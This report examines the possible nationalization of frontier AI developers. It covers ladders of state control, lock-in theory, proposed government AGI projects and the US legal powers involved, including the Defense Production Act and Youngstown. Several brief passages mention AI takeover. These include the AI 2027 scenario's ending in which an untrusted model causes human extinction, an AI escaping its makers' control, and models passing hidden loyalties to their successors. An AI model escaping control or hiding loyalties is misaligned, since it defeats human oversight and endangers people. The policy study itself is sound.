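# Nationalization of Frontier AI and the Shift of Influence to State Officials

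## What would nationalizing frontier AI mean, and what could it lock in?

Nationalization is the transfer of a private company or industry to the state. For frontier AI, the companies would be the frontier developers, the few firms that train the most capable general AI models. The leading American ones are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. China's are mostly private or half-private firms in Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Hangzhou. Several of these companies expect to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all mental work, though definitions vary. Mostly AI safety researchers and defence planners discussed a state takeover of this work until early 2026, when the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out publicly over military uses of Anthropic's models.

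Very few people make the main decisions within the companies. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report, names five people who speak for the industry: Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Demis Hassabis for Google DeepMind, and Mustafa Suleyman for Microsoft's AI business. Formal power can be more complicated. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public, a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company elects and removes a majority of the board. The seven co-founders, through a company of their own, hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and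 that the founders will largely run the company until enough of them leave. After that, according to Reuters in The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), the board splits into three groups with staggered three-year terms, an old defence against hostile takeovers. A government that took over Anthropic would therefore be taking power that is already concentrated in a small group.

### Who owns, and how many are left

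Hard nationalization means the state takes ownership or direct command of frontier developers. Soft nationalization leaves the companies private but gives the state growing control over them through contracts, reviews, security rules or shareholdings. Centralization means only one project trains the most capable models, whoever owns it. People often treat these as the same thing, usually because they picture the Manhattan Project, which had all these features.

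State ownership and centralization can each occur without the other, as telephone systems show. The Chinese state controls three big operators that compete for the same customers, while AT&T, a private company, ran most of the American telephone system for much of the twentieth century. Similarly, Washington could buy controlling stakes in two AI developers and leave them competing, or one developer could outgrow the rest while staying in private hands. Soft nationalization requires neither a state purchase nor a single project. A defence ministry that signs classified contracts with four rival companies gains influence over all of them while they remain separate.

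*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes two ways the market alone might leave only one project. First, training could become so expensive that only one company can afford it. Forethought doubts that costs would rise that far relative to revenue. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two companies can split the revenue and both cover their costs, and antitrust law also discourages monopoly. Second, a company whose models do AI research could use them to improve their successors, and might build a lead that no rival can close, which would give it a monopoly without buying any competitors. Forethought takes this danger more seriously but thinks rules could prevent it, for instance by requiring the leader to sell rivals the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model)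 of systems trained with a tenth of the effective computation of its best one.

Regulation might reduce the number of AI developers. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's proposals for mandatory audits and assessments "regulatory capture", arguing that only large companies can absorb the fixed costs. Sacks has taken a side in this debate, but fixed compliance costs commonly favor large companies in regulated industries, so a government could end up with fewer developers without choosing centralization.

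### A ladder of state control

Government control of an AI company can range from none to full ownership. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, from mid-2026, describes an escalation from visibility to conditional permission to operational integration, with seizure a serious option only if those fail or a crisis strikes. Visibility covers both reading a company's reports and testing its models, so it helps to treat these as separate stages, for five in total.

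| Rung | What the state can do | Who has the last word on a release |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties | Learn of test results, large computing clusters and incidents | The company |
| Pre-release review | Test a model before the public can use it | The company, unless officials lean on it |
| Conditional permission | Block a training run or a release, or attach conditions to it | The state, within the limits of the rule |
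| Classified work | Have models built and run in secure facilities, with priority on computing capacity | The state for its own versions, the company for public ones |
| Ownership | Vote as a shareholder, hold a veto through a golden share (a stake, often tiny, that can block named decisions), or command the company | Whoever holds the deciding votes |

On the third rung, the state gains authority over releases before any shares change hands. The American executive order of June 2026 stops at the second rung. It lets developers voluntarily give the government 30 days with a model before release, and it rules out licensing. In 2026 the government temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model. The Cairo Review found that a cloud provider, the developer, intelligence agencies and the White House had effectively improvised that decision among them, and that nobody could say who had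 the authority to make it. Amodei now wants Congress to settle the question by giving the government power to block training and releases, which would put the United States on the third rung by law. As of the start of December, Congress had not passed such a law.

The same measures can be read as a staircase, where each step prepares the next, or as a menu, from which a government picks whatever combination suits the emergency. Each kind of measure comes in mild and severe versions. A government might put officials on the board of a company it has never inspected, or buy one dangerous start-up outright and regulate the others lightly. The choice of reading matters for forecasting, because the staircase implies that government ownership is not a near-term concern until the middle steps are in place, while the menu allows it to come before them. Recent American behaviour gives the menu reading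 some support. The Trump administration took a stake in the chipmaker Intel and floated public stakes in AI developers in the same period that it rejected licensing for models. The Cairo Review itself allows for jumps, and lists four triggers that could speed things up: a model that crosses a recognized danger threshold, a major training run that officials learn of too late, military dependence on the models, and a shock from abroad such as a Chinese breakthrough.

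The weaker forms of state control, such as reporting and approval requirements, hardly count as nationalization. Drug companies face both and are not considered nationalized. The term fits when the state's roles accumulate, so that the same government is a developer's regulator, a customer it depends on, and perhaps also its shareholder.

China shows how much control a state can have without formal nationalization. Beijing can register models, allocate computing power, direct state-owned firms to buy or partner, and pass instructions through party channels. The Cairo Review calls this state steering. It argues that Beijing has not seized the companies partly because it can already do much of what it wants, and partly because a takeover might drive away the engineers who make them valuable. On this account, China is farther from formal nationalization than many Americans assume, but closer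 to practical control than the United States is.

### Lock-in, and the reasons to doubt it

Who controls AI matters more if some of the controller's choices could outlast the next election or product, as some people fear. Lock-in means that a state of affairs, such as a set of values or a distribution of power, becomes very hard to reverse for a very long time. The idea is mostly associated with longtermism, the view that improving the far future is among the most important things people can do now.

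In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman say that a feature of the world locks in at a given time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and a much smaller set of outcomes has any real probability afterwards. A locked-in feature can still change. If either the United States or China came to dominate the world after building AGI, its system of government might go on changing for centuries, but its victory would have ruled out a large set of futures.

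The philosopher William MacAskill quotes this definition with approval in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) but finds the word "lock-in" awkward because it suggests that escape is impossible. He worries most about cases where the people in charge could change course but never do. He prefers the term "persistent path-dependence", which applies to an event if it could easily have gone otherwise, its effects last for a meaningful fraction of civilization's lifetime, and those effects predictably change how good the future is likely to be. *What is lock in* collects several definitions, including a stricter one from Riedel that requires a single decision-making agency at the top of the world order, run by an AGI with values that never change. By that standard, no national government could lock in anything unless it first took over the world. That seems too strict here, since a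 state that made its rule permanent at home would still have locked in the political future of everyone who lives there.

Rulers have always wanted their arrangements to last, but MacAskill argues that they failed for reasons technology could remove. They died, they could not fix the next generation's values, and no institution reliably carried out their wishes afterward. In his account, a dominant government might overcome these limits by writing a constitution and training an AGI to enforce it. It would put police and military machines under the AGI's authority and store copies of the system in several places. It would periodically reload the original copy to check whether the working versions had drifted, as if Americans could ask Madison what he meant. Leaders might also live indefinitely, through medicine or as digital minds. Most new minds would be AI systems whose preferences somebody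 chose, so a regime might not even need to watch its population. The shocks that brought down past regimes, such as foreign rivals, plagues and new inventions, might become rare.

A government could lock in its rule in stages. It might secure itself for only ten years, use them to secure the next twenty, and use those twenty to secure forty more. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". It implies that the point of no return could come well before anybody has the means of permanent rule. He guesses that the spread of possible values for the future will shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover. This is one philosopher's estimate, and nobody has a way to check it.

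The main reason to doubt a lock-in is historical. Civilization has been in flux throughout recorded history, and almost nothing that anyone tried to fix has stayed fixed, so the effects of present choices will probably wash out too. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles. The comparison shows that flux can end, which few people dispute, but it gives no reason to expect the end soon. His case for that depends on an AGI that enforces a constitution, and nobody has shown how to take the first step, which is to build a system that reliably keeps the goal its makers gave it. Altman and Brockman, who have every commercial reason to sound confident, warned in November that even a perfectly aligned AI far beyond human understanding might be beyond human control. An AI that escaped its makers' control could still bring about a lock-in, though not the one they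 had planned.

Others who take the far future seriously also have doubts about lock-in. The economist Robin Hanson agreed with most of MacAskill's book *What We Owe The Future* but thought it mixed things up on value lock-in (*MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Overcoming Bias). Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this may be the most important century in history, named lock-in as one of the weakest points of his own argument (*Weak point in "most important century"*, Cold Takes). He called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and admitted that no in-depth technical report supported it. *AGI and Lock-in* has since partly filled that gap, though it relies on argument because there is no case to observe.

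Stability for millions of years is therefore possible, but it depends on unproven technology. Who controls AI matters even if the arrangements last for a much shorter time. Fifty years, through the period in which AI takes over much of the work of governing, would be long enough to count as lock-in for most people alive today.

### The decisions that could last

Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it. Only some of those choices look hard to undo.

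The most important of them is probably what a model values and whom it obeys. A developer can set this out in a model specification, a document describing how the model should behave and whose instructions it should follow. If AI systems come to staff ministries, police forces and armies, the specification will determine whether they carry out unlawful orders, and so whether a small group could use them for a coup. MacAskill's self-enforcing constitution is in effect a model specification backed by military force.

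The way developers build the next generation of models comes close to lock-in, because models increasingly help to make their successors and could pass on a hidden flaw or loyalty. Amodei has suggested that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Commercial pressure discourages such a wait. As Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing, the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

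Nationalizing frontier AI could reduce other people's power by limiting their access to it. Companies that compete have a strong reason to sell their best systems widely. Forethought points out that a single project would lack that reason, and that everyone outside it would then have weaker tools for objecting to what it does. Private companies can restrict access too, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it kept its Mythos model from the general public and gave it to selected technology companies and organizations responsible for critical software.

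Decisions about pace are easier to reverse. Anthropic has delayed pre-training its next flagship model, the most expensive stage of building one, by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei said that no safety incident caused the delay and that he would extend it if security had not improved enough. A company can end such a pause quickly. Pace still matters for lock-in because it determines how long everyone else has to notice and resist a bad decision.

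Publishing a model's weights cannot be undone, whereas a developer can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers. Military use matters because an AI system can enforce a political order only if it commands force. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and whoever wins such disputes will set the terms on which the armed forces use AI.

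Leverage is the chance that a person's or group's effort changes a decision that then lasts. It is greatest when a few people decide, outsiders can get them to listen, and the decision is hard to reverse.

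## What government-led AGI projects have been proposed or predicted?

Some advocates of government-led AGI development want the United States to beat China. Others want a single project because a developer with no close rival could slow down. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of the industry and share in its profits. Other writers have tried to predict how a government takeover would happen, whether or not it is desirable. The designs differ widely on who would own the project, who would command it, who could use its models and when it would end.

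### Plans to win the race

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to study the security side of trade with China, recommended a programme to reach AGI first, modelled on the Manhattan Project that secretly built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. The commission asked Congress for multiyear contracts and funding for the leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and wanted the defence secretary to give AI supplies top priority in defence production. The plan is milder than the comparison suggests and amounts to soft nationalization, because it doesn't require the state to own a company or merge rivals. The recommendation is only a few lines long and doesn't specify who would command the programme, whether allies could join, or what would happen once AGI arrived.

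Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run the AI and national security company Gladstone AI, published a much fuller plan in *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025). The paper considers how the United States could build superintelligence, meaning AI significantly more capable than people at every task. They spent a year on the paper and interviewed more than 100 people, including special forces operators, intelligence professionals and executives at frontier developers.

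They argue for involving the state mainly on security grounds. In November 2024 they toured a data centre with former special forces operators, one of whom described how to destroy a key component for under $20,000. The site's security lead guessed that repairs would take at least six months, and the facility was worth about $2 billion. They also worried about supply chains. Servers contain a small controller chip that keeps running when the machine is off and can read some of its most basic software, and one Taiwanese company makes 70% of these chips. Several teams have studied whether existing data centres could be upgraded to withstand a hostile state and have preliminarily concluded that they could not, so a national project would have to build new ones.

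Harris and Harris also believe that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier developer. If they are right, the United States has no lead to protect, because China can copy a breakthrough soon after a company makes it. Chinese officials might learn of it before American officials do, since American agencies cannot lawfully spy on American companies.

The evidence for these claims is uneven. The repair time came from someone responsible for the site. The claim about penetration relies heavily on unnamed insiders, and on public cases such as the Google engineer who passed trade secrets to Chinese firms. Those cases show that China tries and sometimes succeeds, but they fall far short of showing that it has penetrated every company. Harris and Harris also blacked out many passages, so outsiders cannot check some of the most alarming parts.

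Under one proposal, the companies would stay private and build the AI, while the Department of Energy would supervise because it has experience with supercomputers, nuclear security and large infrastructure. Most of the energy, defence and security specialists interviewed for the proposal, some of them in government, doubted that officials could run frontier AI from day to day. Officials would therefore stick to high-level supervision and closely watch security, whether people can control the AI, and the chain of command.

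Harris and Harris would similarly split the funding between private investors and the government. In 2025 analysts expected the big cloud companies to spend $300 billion on infrastructure, almost a fifth of the federal government's discretionary budget, and Harris and Harris thought a national project would cost significantly more than that each year. Private investors would keep paying for more capable models, in return for profits from the models that the project judged safe to sell. The government would pay for security, control and oversight, which investors have little reason to fund. The plan would also concentrate investment in one project, possibly by merging the leading developers, which would centralize development without the state buying those companies.

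Harris and Harris think defence alone will fail, so their plan for winning includes counterintelligence teams to disrupt Chinese AI work from the first day. They rule out cooperation with China or Russia for now and would offer allies a share of the benefits. They accept that the plan could provoke retaliation, but argue that a private company on the verge of superintelligence would provoke it too.

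Harris and Harris are much less clear about who would set the project's goals. They want its leaders to answer to elected representatives, and they worry that a four-year political appointee could end up with more power than any leader in history. They don't specify which decisions would count as major or how many people would have to approve them. They set no end date, but they say the project should be able to halt if spies break in, if control of a superintelligence looks too difficult, or if oversight starts to fail. They also say it should have an "offramp" through which its technology reaches the open market.

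### Plans to slow it down

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, the Cambridge researcher Belfield (2024) proposes a partnership between the United States, other democracies and the big Western AI and chip companies. A main reason for including allies is that a country with a comfortable lead can use some of it to work on safety, a point Harris and Harris also accept. Britain, the Netherlands, France, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia are candidates. They would help pay for computing clusters that could cost hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. They also control things the United States needs, such as Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese factories.

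Belfield's closest comparison is the F-35 fighter, which a lead American contractor builds with subcontractors from allied countries. An ally's contribution affects its access. He notes that the F-35 is notorious for delays and overspending. In the AI version, Washington would make the decisions, while allies and companies could object and could leave if they disliked the result. He considers giving members a vote but thinks the United States would refuse because it might be outvoted.

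The partnership would start with a pilot, in which governments would commit to buying the next generation of AI chips in advance, build one cluster and train one frontier model. If the pilot went well, they would repeat it with each new generation of chips, roughly every one to two years. Later, chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps only to the partnership for a set period. Private developers could join or wait for the older chips. No law would ban them from training a frontier model, but they would struggle to buy the hardware. Belfield acknowledges that this could reduce the number of frontier projects from about four to one.

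People in member countries would access the models either through a central service or through licensed companies and agencies that hold copies of the weights. China would not be a member. In the last phase, the partnership would exchange information about training runs with its adversaries, much as arms control treaties let rivals check on each other. Belfield thinks this would reassure them, since training runs would be hard to hide in a project with many partners. He gives no date or condition for ending the partnership.

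Belfield compares his plan for an allied project with a private project and a purely national one on seven properties. He ranks the allied project first on five, including safety and legitimacy, second to the national project on security, and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgment, but his doubt about feasibility seems right. Allies could bargain for a real role only by threatening to build something without the United States, and he concedes that this threat has a weakness, because the East Asian countries that make the chips rely on American protection against China.

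Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) proposes a project in which other countries have a formal vote and real influence over a small number of decisions, while the United States runs everything else. The idea comes from Intelsat, the international organization that built the first global satellite communications network. The project is meant to gain time. If AI started improving itself very quickly, a project with a monopoly could pause for a few months, which competing companies might not dare to do. It is also meant to stop any single country from ending up in sole control of superintelligence.

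Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* contains a draft treaty whose nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could buy in later. Members would agree not to train any model with more than 10^27 calculations without the project's approval. By Belfield's figures, that limit is about 50 times the number of calculations used to train GPT-4. One or more companies would develop AGI under contract, but the project would own the models.

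Votes would depend on investment. The United States would hold 52%, the other founders 15% between them, and countries that keep to the rules another 10%. The remaining 23% would be for sale, and companies could buy some of it but could not vote. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes. These include which company gets the contract, when to deploy a model, whether to publish its weights, and what limits to place on its model specification. Forethought suggests one such limit, that the AI must not be loyal to any single country or person.

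The United States could have more voting power than its 52% stake suggests. If companies bought the whole 23% and those shares carried no votes, it would hold 67.5% of the votes (52 of 77), enough to pass major decisions alone. Forethought's outline prevents this by also requiring the agreement of two thirds of the founding countries (six of nine), but the draft treaty omits that rule. Without it, the other countries could end up as investors in a project the United States controls.

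The plan would also place half of the computing capacity outside the United States and give every founding government access to kill switches, though Forethought suspects that Washington would refuse to accept them. Countries outside the project that behaved well would get a share of the profits, access to the models released for sale, and promises that nobody would use the AI against their sovereignty. Those that did not would lose all AI-related trade. The draft treaty also has an end date, which is rare in these designs. Members would have to replace the arrangement within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. That seems wise if, as Forethought fears, the first project to build AGI could grow into something like a world government.

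Forethought published all this as unfinished work and has no plans to continue it. The writer has also become more hesitant, and now thinks it more likely that AI self-improvement will be fairly muted and that ordinary commercial pressure will make the systems safe. If both are true, there is less need for a monopoly that can pause AI development.

### Plans to share the wealth

Sanders introduced his bill in June 2026. According to AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026), it would impose a one-time 50% tax, paid in shares, on companies that reach $200 million a year in AI sales, including those that reach that threshold later. The shares would go into a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund, which Sanders expects to be worth about $7 trillion. A yearly dividend of 5% would pay each American more than $1,000.

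Under Bernie Sanders's bill, a seven-member commission nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate would use the voting shares to block decisions that hurt the public. Shortly before Sanders introduced the bill, PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes in AI* reported that the government would also get equal representation on company boards. With half the votes and half the seats, the government could block a decision more easily than force one through. Half of the stock might give it less than half of the power at Anthropic, where the co-founders already control general shareholder votes.

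The companies would remain separate, and the bill contains no plan for building AGI. It could still change the race, because the same seven people would vote half the shares of every large competitor. They would be well placed to have all the developers delay their next models together, which antitrust law makes hard for the companies to arrange themselves. A president who had chosen most of the commission could also use that power for other purposes.

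The bill has virtually no chance of passing, according to TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*. Critics point out that Norway's fund, which Sanders admires, limits its stake to 10% of any public company. Milder versions have support in the industry. OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund, and Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reported that the company would donate shares to start it. In October 2026 the national security journalist Spencer Ackerman also argued for public ownership of AI.

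Both OpenAI's fund and Sanders's would give citizens money, but only Sanders's is designed to take power from the people who run the companies. With either fund, a government that depends on AI dividends would have a reason to keep AI revenue growing, even when its regulators want to slow the industry down.

### Predictions of a takeover

The best-known prediction comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024 after accusing him of leaking. In his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, he argues that AI will soon do most AI research, that frightening demonstrations or attacks will follow, and that the government will then step in. He expects some form of government AGI project, which he calls "The Project", by 2027 or 2028.

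Aschenbrenner is fairly relaxed about the legal form of the project he predicts, though people often describe it as nationalization. He compares the arrangement to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and imagines a joint venture between developers, cloud companies and the government that the companies join more or less voluntarily. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site under a government chain of command. Close democratic allies would contribute, and a wider group of countries would receive peaceful uses of the technology. The essay also recommends much of this, and its popularity in Washington might make the prediction slightly more likely to come true.

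He expected the mood in Washington to turn serious around 2026 or 2027, and it has started to. In 2026 the Pentagon fought with Anthropic over military uses of its models, officials restricted access to Fable 5, and the White House created a channel for testing models before release. He also warned in June 2024 that American developers would leak key AGI breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period has ended, but nobody outside the intelligence agencies can say with confidence whether he was right. Harris and Harris would probably say he was, based on evidence outsiders cannot check. The government project he predicted is not due yet. As of late 2026 the developers remained separate private companies, and the June executive order had rejected even a licensing system, which would have been a much smaller step than a joint venture.

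*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, describes month by month how the US government gains influence over the leading AI developer, a fictional company called OpenBrain. After China steals one of OpenBrain's models in early 2027, officials tighten security and supervision but hold off on nationalizing the company. That October, a whistleblower leaks evidence that OpenBrain's newest model cannot be trusted. After a public outcry, the government expands its contract with the company and sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders.

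The committee must decide whether to keep using the suspect model. In one ending the committee keeps using it, and AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the other it slows down, and the president moves rivals' computing power to OpenBrain under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct and prioritize private production for national defence. In that ending, the committee's members end up controlling superintelligence.

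The scenario is fiction, so it is not evidence that any of this will happen. It shows how a few officials could gain shared command of the most important project in the world through a larger contract and a committee, without the government buying the company or passing a new law. The outcome in the scenario also depends on who is on the committee that month.

### What might trigger a takeover

The trigger in Sanders's bill is $200 million in sales. Forethought has suggested a different trigger, a capability threshold that governments agree on beforehand. Once AI crossed it, the United States would pause frontier development for a month and convene other countries to write treaties. Forethought is unsure whether anyone could enforce this.

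The more likely triggers, including the four American ones in The Cairo Review, are harder to define because they depend on what frightened officials believe at the time. The first is a model crossing a recognized danger threshold, which has arguably begun to happen. When Anthropic decided that Mythos was too risky for general release, it accepted that some models are too consequential to treat as ordinary products, and an official who wants more control can now cite that decision.

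Officials could still learn of a major training run too late, because the testing set up by the June executive order is voluntary and happens only before a release. A company that used a powerful new model only for its own research might never reach the testing stage, and this may be the kind of model officials should worry about.

The military has also begun to depend on AI companies. The National Security Agency reportedly uses Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, and Anthropic has placed engineers inside the agency. If that dependence grew, commanders would probably insist on guaranteed access and the power to overrule the company. In Congress, a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence, which The Cairo Review reads as early contingency planning.

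Beijing has triggers of its own, and The Cairo Review lists five. China might take harder measures if:

- one developer became indispensable and resisted instructions;
- a model caused a serious safety or political incident;
- a crisis broke out over Taiwan, or sanctions threatened its access to computing power;
- American or allied developers crossed a dangerous threshold while China still relied on private companies with their own priorities;
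- its developers moved too much of their computing, or their ownership, abroad.

Even then it would probably begin with tighter licensing and direct instructions, and seize a company only if those failed.

The two lists are connected because an AI breakthrough in either the United States or China gives the other government a reason to tighten its control. Each government can also mistake the other's moderate steps for preparations to militarize AI. Chinese analysts, for example, treat Anthropic's engineers at the National Security Agency as proof that Washington will not let a company's values constrain it. A government could therefore announce a national project mainly because it believed the other side already had one.

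### Why a single project may never come

A trigger might lead only to more supervision. Many analysts doubt that the government would merge frontier development into one state-run project, and the obvious reason is the price. Sanders estimates that a half stake in the large AI companies is worth $7 trillion, which puts their total value at about $14 trillion. Belfield argues that the state would have to pay the market price or expropriate the owners, who would fight expropriation in court and in politics. Sanders's tax is meant to avoid the price, although shareholders would presumably fight that too.

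Nationalization could also damage what the government wanted to own. Frontier AI at Google and Microsoft is closely tied to their other businesses, so the state could not easily separate it. Employees receive much of their pay in shares and could lose a lot of money. Technology companies make up around a third of the value of the S&P 500, so a botched takeover could crash the stock market. American officials also tend to credit competition for their country's lead, and they have hardly tried anything like this for decades.

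The most practical objection to nationalization is that the government may not need to own the AI companies. It can require reports and security clearances, put officials inside the companies, buy classified versions of their models, and control who gets chips or which customers the companies may serve. Combining these measures would probably cover most national security worries at far less cost, and officials could tighten them as circumstances changed, keeping nationalization as a last resort.

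People who disagree reply that this reasoning assumes AI is a normal technology. They note that the United States has taken extreme measures in wars and financial crises, and argue that officials who believed superintelligence was a few months away would not let a lawsuit or a falling stock market stop them. If so, the obstacles are weak evidence of what would happen in the cases that matter most. The forecast depends mostly on how frightened officials become and how quickly.

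The fear would probably have to build up, though. Politicians rarely go from ordinary regulation to taking over an industry in a couple of months. A change of mind might take two to five years, and they would try weaker measures first. If those worked, they might never need a takeover. The government might also gain nearly as much control as an owner through private pressure, without announcing anything. Forecasts about formal nationalization would then miss how much control the government had.

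Events so far fit gradual control better than a sudden merger. But they are weak evidence against a sudden merger, since those who expect one predict it only after a shock that has not happened yet. The Cairo Review expects an outcome in between, with developers becoming something like defence contractors, privately owned but dependent on the state, unless a sudden jump in capabilities changes the politics.

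### The designs compared

The table sets out who would hold which power in each design. "Open" means that the proposal or scenario does not settle the question.

| Design and purpose | Owner | Commander | Who may join | Who sets the goals | Who gets the models | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Manhattan Project-like" programme, to win | The companies | Open | American AI, cloud and data centre companies | Congress | Open | Open |
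| Energy Department partnership, to win | Private investors | Companies, with the department supervising | American developers; allies share benefits | Open | The project, then buyers of models cleared for sale | No date; halts if security, control or oversight fails |
| Allied partnership, to gain a lead and use it for safety | Governments and companies together | Washington, after consultation | Democratic allies and Western companies | Mostly Washington | Users and licensed bodies in member countries | Agreements with adversaries, but no end date |
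| Intelsat for AGI, to slow down | Members, 52% American | Washington day to day | Nine founders, then other countries | A two-thirds vote | Members and countries that keep the rules | Replaced five years after AGI or in 2045, whichever is sooner |
| Sanders's wealth fund, to share profits | Half public, half private | Company boards | Compulsory above $200 million in AI sales | Boards, with a commission able to block | Customers, as now | Open |
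| "The Project", a prediction | Joint venture or contractors | The government | American developers and close allies | The government | The state first, then peaceful uses for others | Open |
| *AI 2027*, a prediction | One private company | Company and officials in a committee | One company | The committee | The company and the government | AI takeover, or committee control of superintelligence |

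## By what legal and financial means could the US government take control?

Existing law gives presidents a good deal of power over what a privately owned AI company sells and to whom, some power over chips and data centres, and very little over who owns the company or works there. Full government ownership would almost certainly require a new act of Congress.

### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act (DPA) had seven titles when Congress passed it in 1950. Title II, the closest to nationalization, let the president requisition property for defence. Congress let that title lapse on June 30, 1953, according to testimony by the Congressional Research Service (2025). The titles on wages and prices, labour disputes and consumer credit lapsed the same year, leaving three.

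Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the president make a company accept defence contracts and put them ahead of its other work. He can also allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on conditions he chooses. *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (Neenan and Nicastro, 2023) describes how presidents have delegated much of this power to cabinet departments by executive order. For AI, the main one would be the Commerce Department, which lets the Pentagon place priority orders itself. Anyone who wilfully disobeys risks a fine or up to a year in prison.

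Agencies routinely use priority orders, including for software. An AI developer that received one would have to serve the Pentagon first, with the same product it sells everyone else. Compelled contracts and allocation are much less tested. After the Pentagon threatened to use the act against Anthropic, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) argued in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that a lot depends on whether officials want an existing product or a new one. By default, a company may reject an order for something it does not supply.

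If officials demanded a model without the developer's usage restrictions, they could argue that it was the same model on different terms, and the developer could reply that the restrictions are part of what it sells. Rozenshtein thinks the broad allocation wording arguably favours the government here. Retraining a model to remove its safeguards looks much more like making a new product, and the Supreme Court has become sceptical of officials who claim vast powers based on vague wording. A demand for the weights would probably face the same objection if the company sells only access to its models.

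Allocation fits computing power better, because chips are materials and data centres are facilities. In a footnote to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) suggests that the government could claim so much computing power for its own project that nobody else could train a frontier model. This would in effect ban other frontier projects without changing who owns them, though she notes that people dispute whether it is feasible, especially without Congress or the courts. Before controlling the general civilian supply of a material, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that the military's needs would otherwise cause real hardship in the civilian market. Many developers rent their computing power, so officials could cut one off through an order to its cloud provider.

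Title III of the Defense Production Act provides money through loans, guarantees, purchases and subsidies. The president needs an act of Congress to spend more than $50 million on purchases and subsidies for a single industrial shortfall, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Title III can help a willing company expand but cannot force anyone to sell.

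Title VII of the Defense Production Act lets officials demand information. President Biden used it in 2023 to make developers report their training runs and test results, under an order that has since been rescinded. The Conference Board's *Reauthorization of Defense Production Act* explains that Title VII also allows agreements between companies that might otherwise break antitrust law. If officials sponsored one, such an agreement might be the simplest lawful way for rival developers to pause training together.

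Most of the act is due to expire on December 11, 2026, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), the text of the current stopgap. The section on agreements between companies is permanent. Congress will probably extend the rest, and the White House has already prepared for another stopgap until March 31, according to the law firm Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026). But the act lapsed in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense.

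A House committee has voted 41–0 for a bill that would confine Title I of the Defense Production Act to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. This might not be much of an obstacle, because a president could declare a national emergency over AI fairly easily. The version in the House Rules Committee's *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) would also limit control of a material's civilian distribution to one year, which would be a bigger obstacle for a project that depended on monopolizing chips.

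### Seizure and compensation

In April 1952, with steelworkers about to strike during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court ruled against Truman six to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the power to seize property had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that commanding the armed forces did not entitle a president to take private property to keep factories running. Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents such a power in 1947.

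Later courts have relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. Jackson thought that a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorized an action, weakest when Congress opposes it, and in a "zone of twilight" when Congress has been silent. A president who seized a frontier developer today without authorization from Congress would be in that zone at best. Title II was still in force in 1952, but Truman had not met its conditions, and Congress let it lapse a year later. A developer's lawyers would argue that, by letting it lapse, Congress refused the president this power. Their argument would be stronger if Congress now voted down a bill that allowed nationalization.

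Truman had also declined to use a narrower power that is still in force. Under the Selective Service Act of 1948, the president can order goods that Congress has authorized for the armed forces and take possession of a plant if its owner refuses to deliver. A similar law applies during a war or when one is imminent. Congress wrote both laws with factories in mind, and it is far from clear that a court would accept a model as the goods or a data centre as the plant. Without new legislation, though, these laws are the closest the government has to a seizure power.

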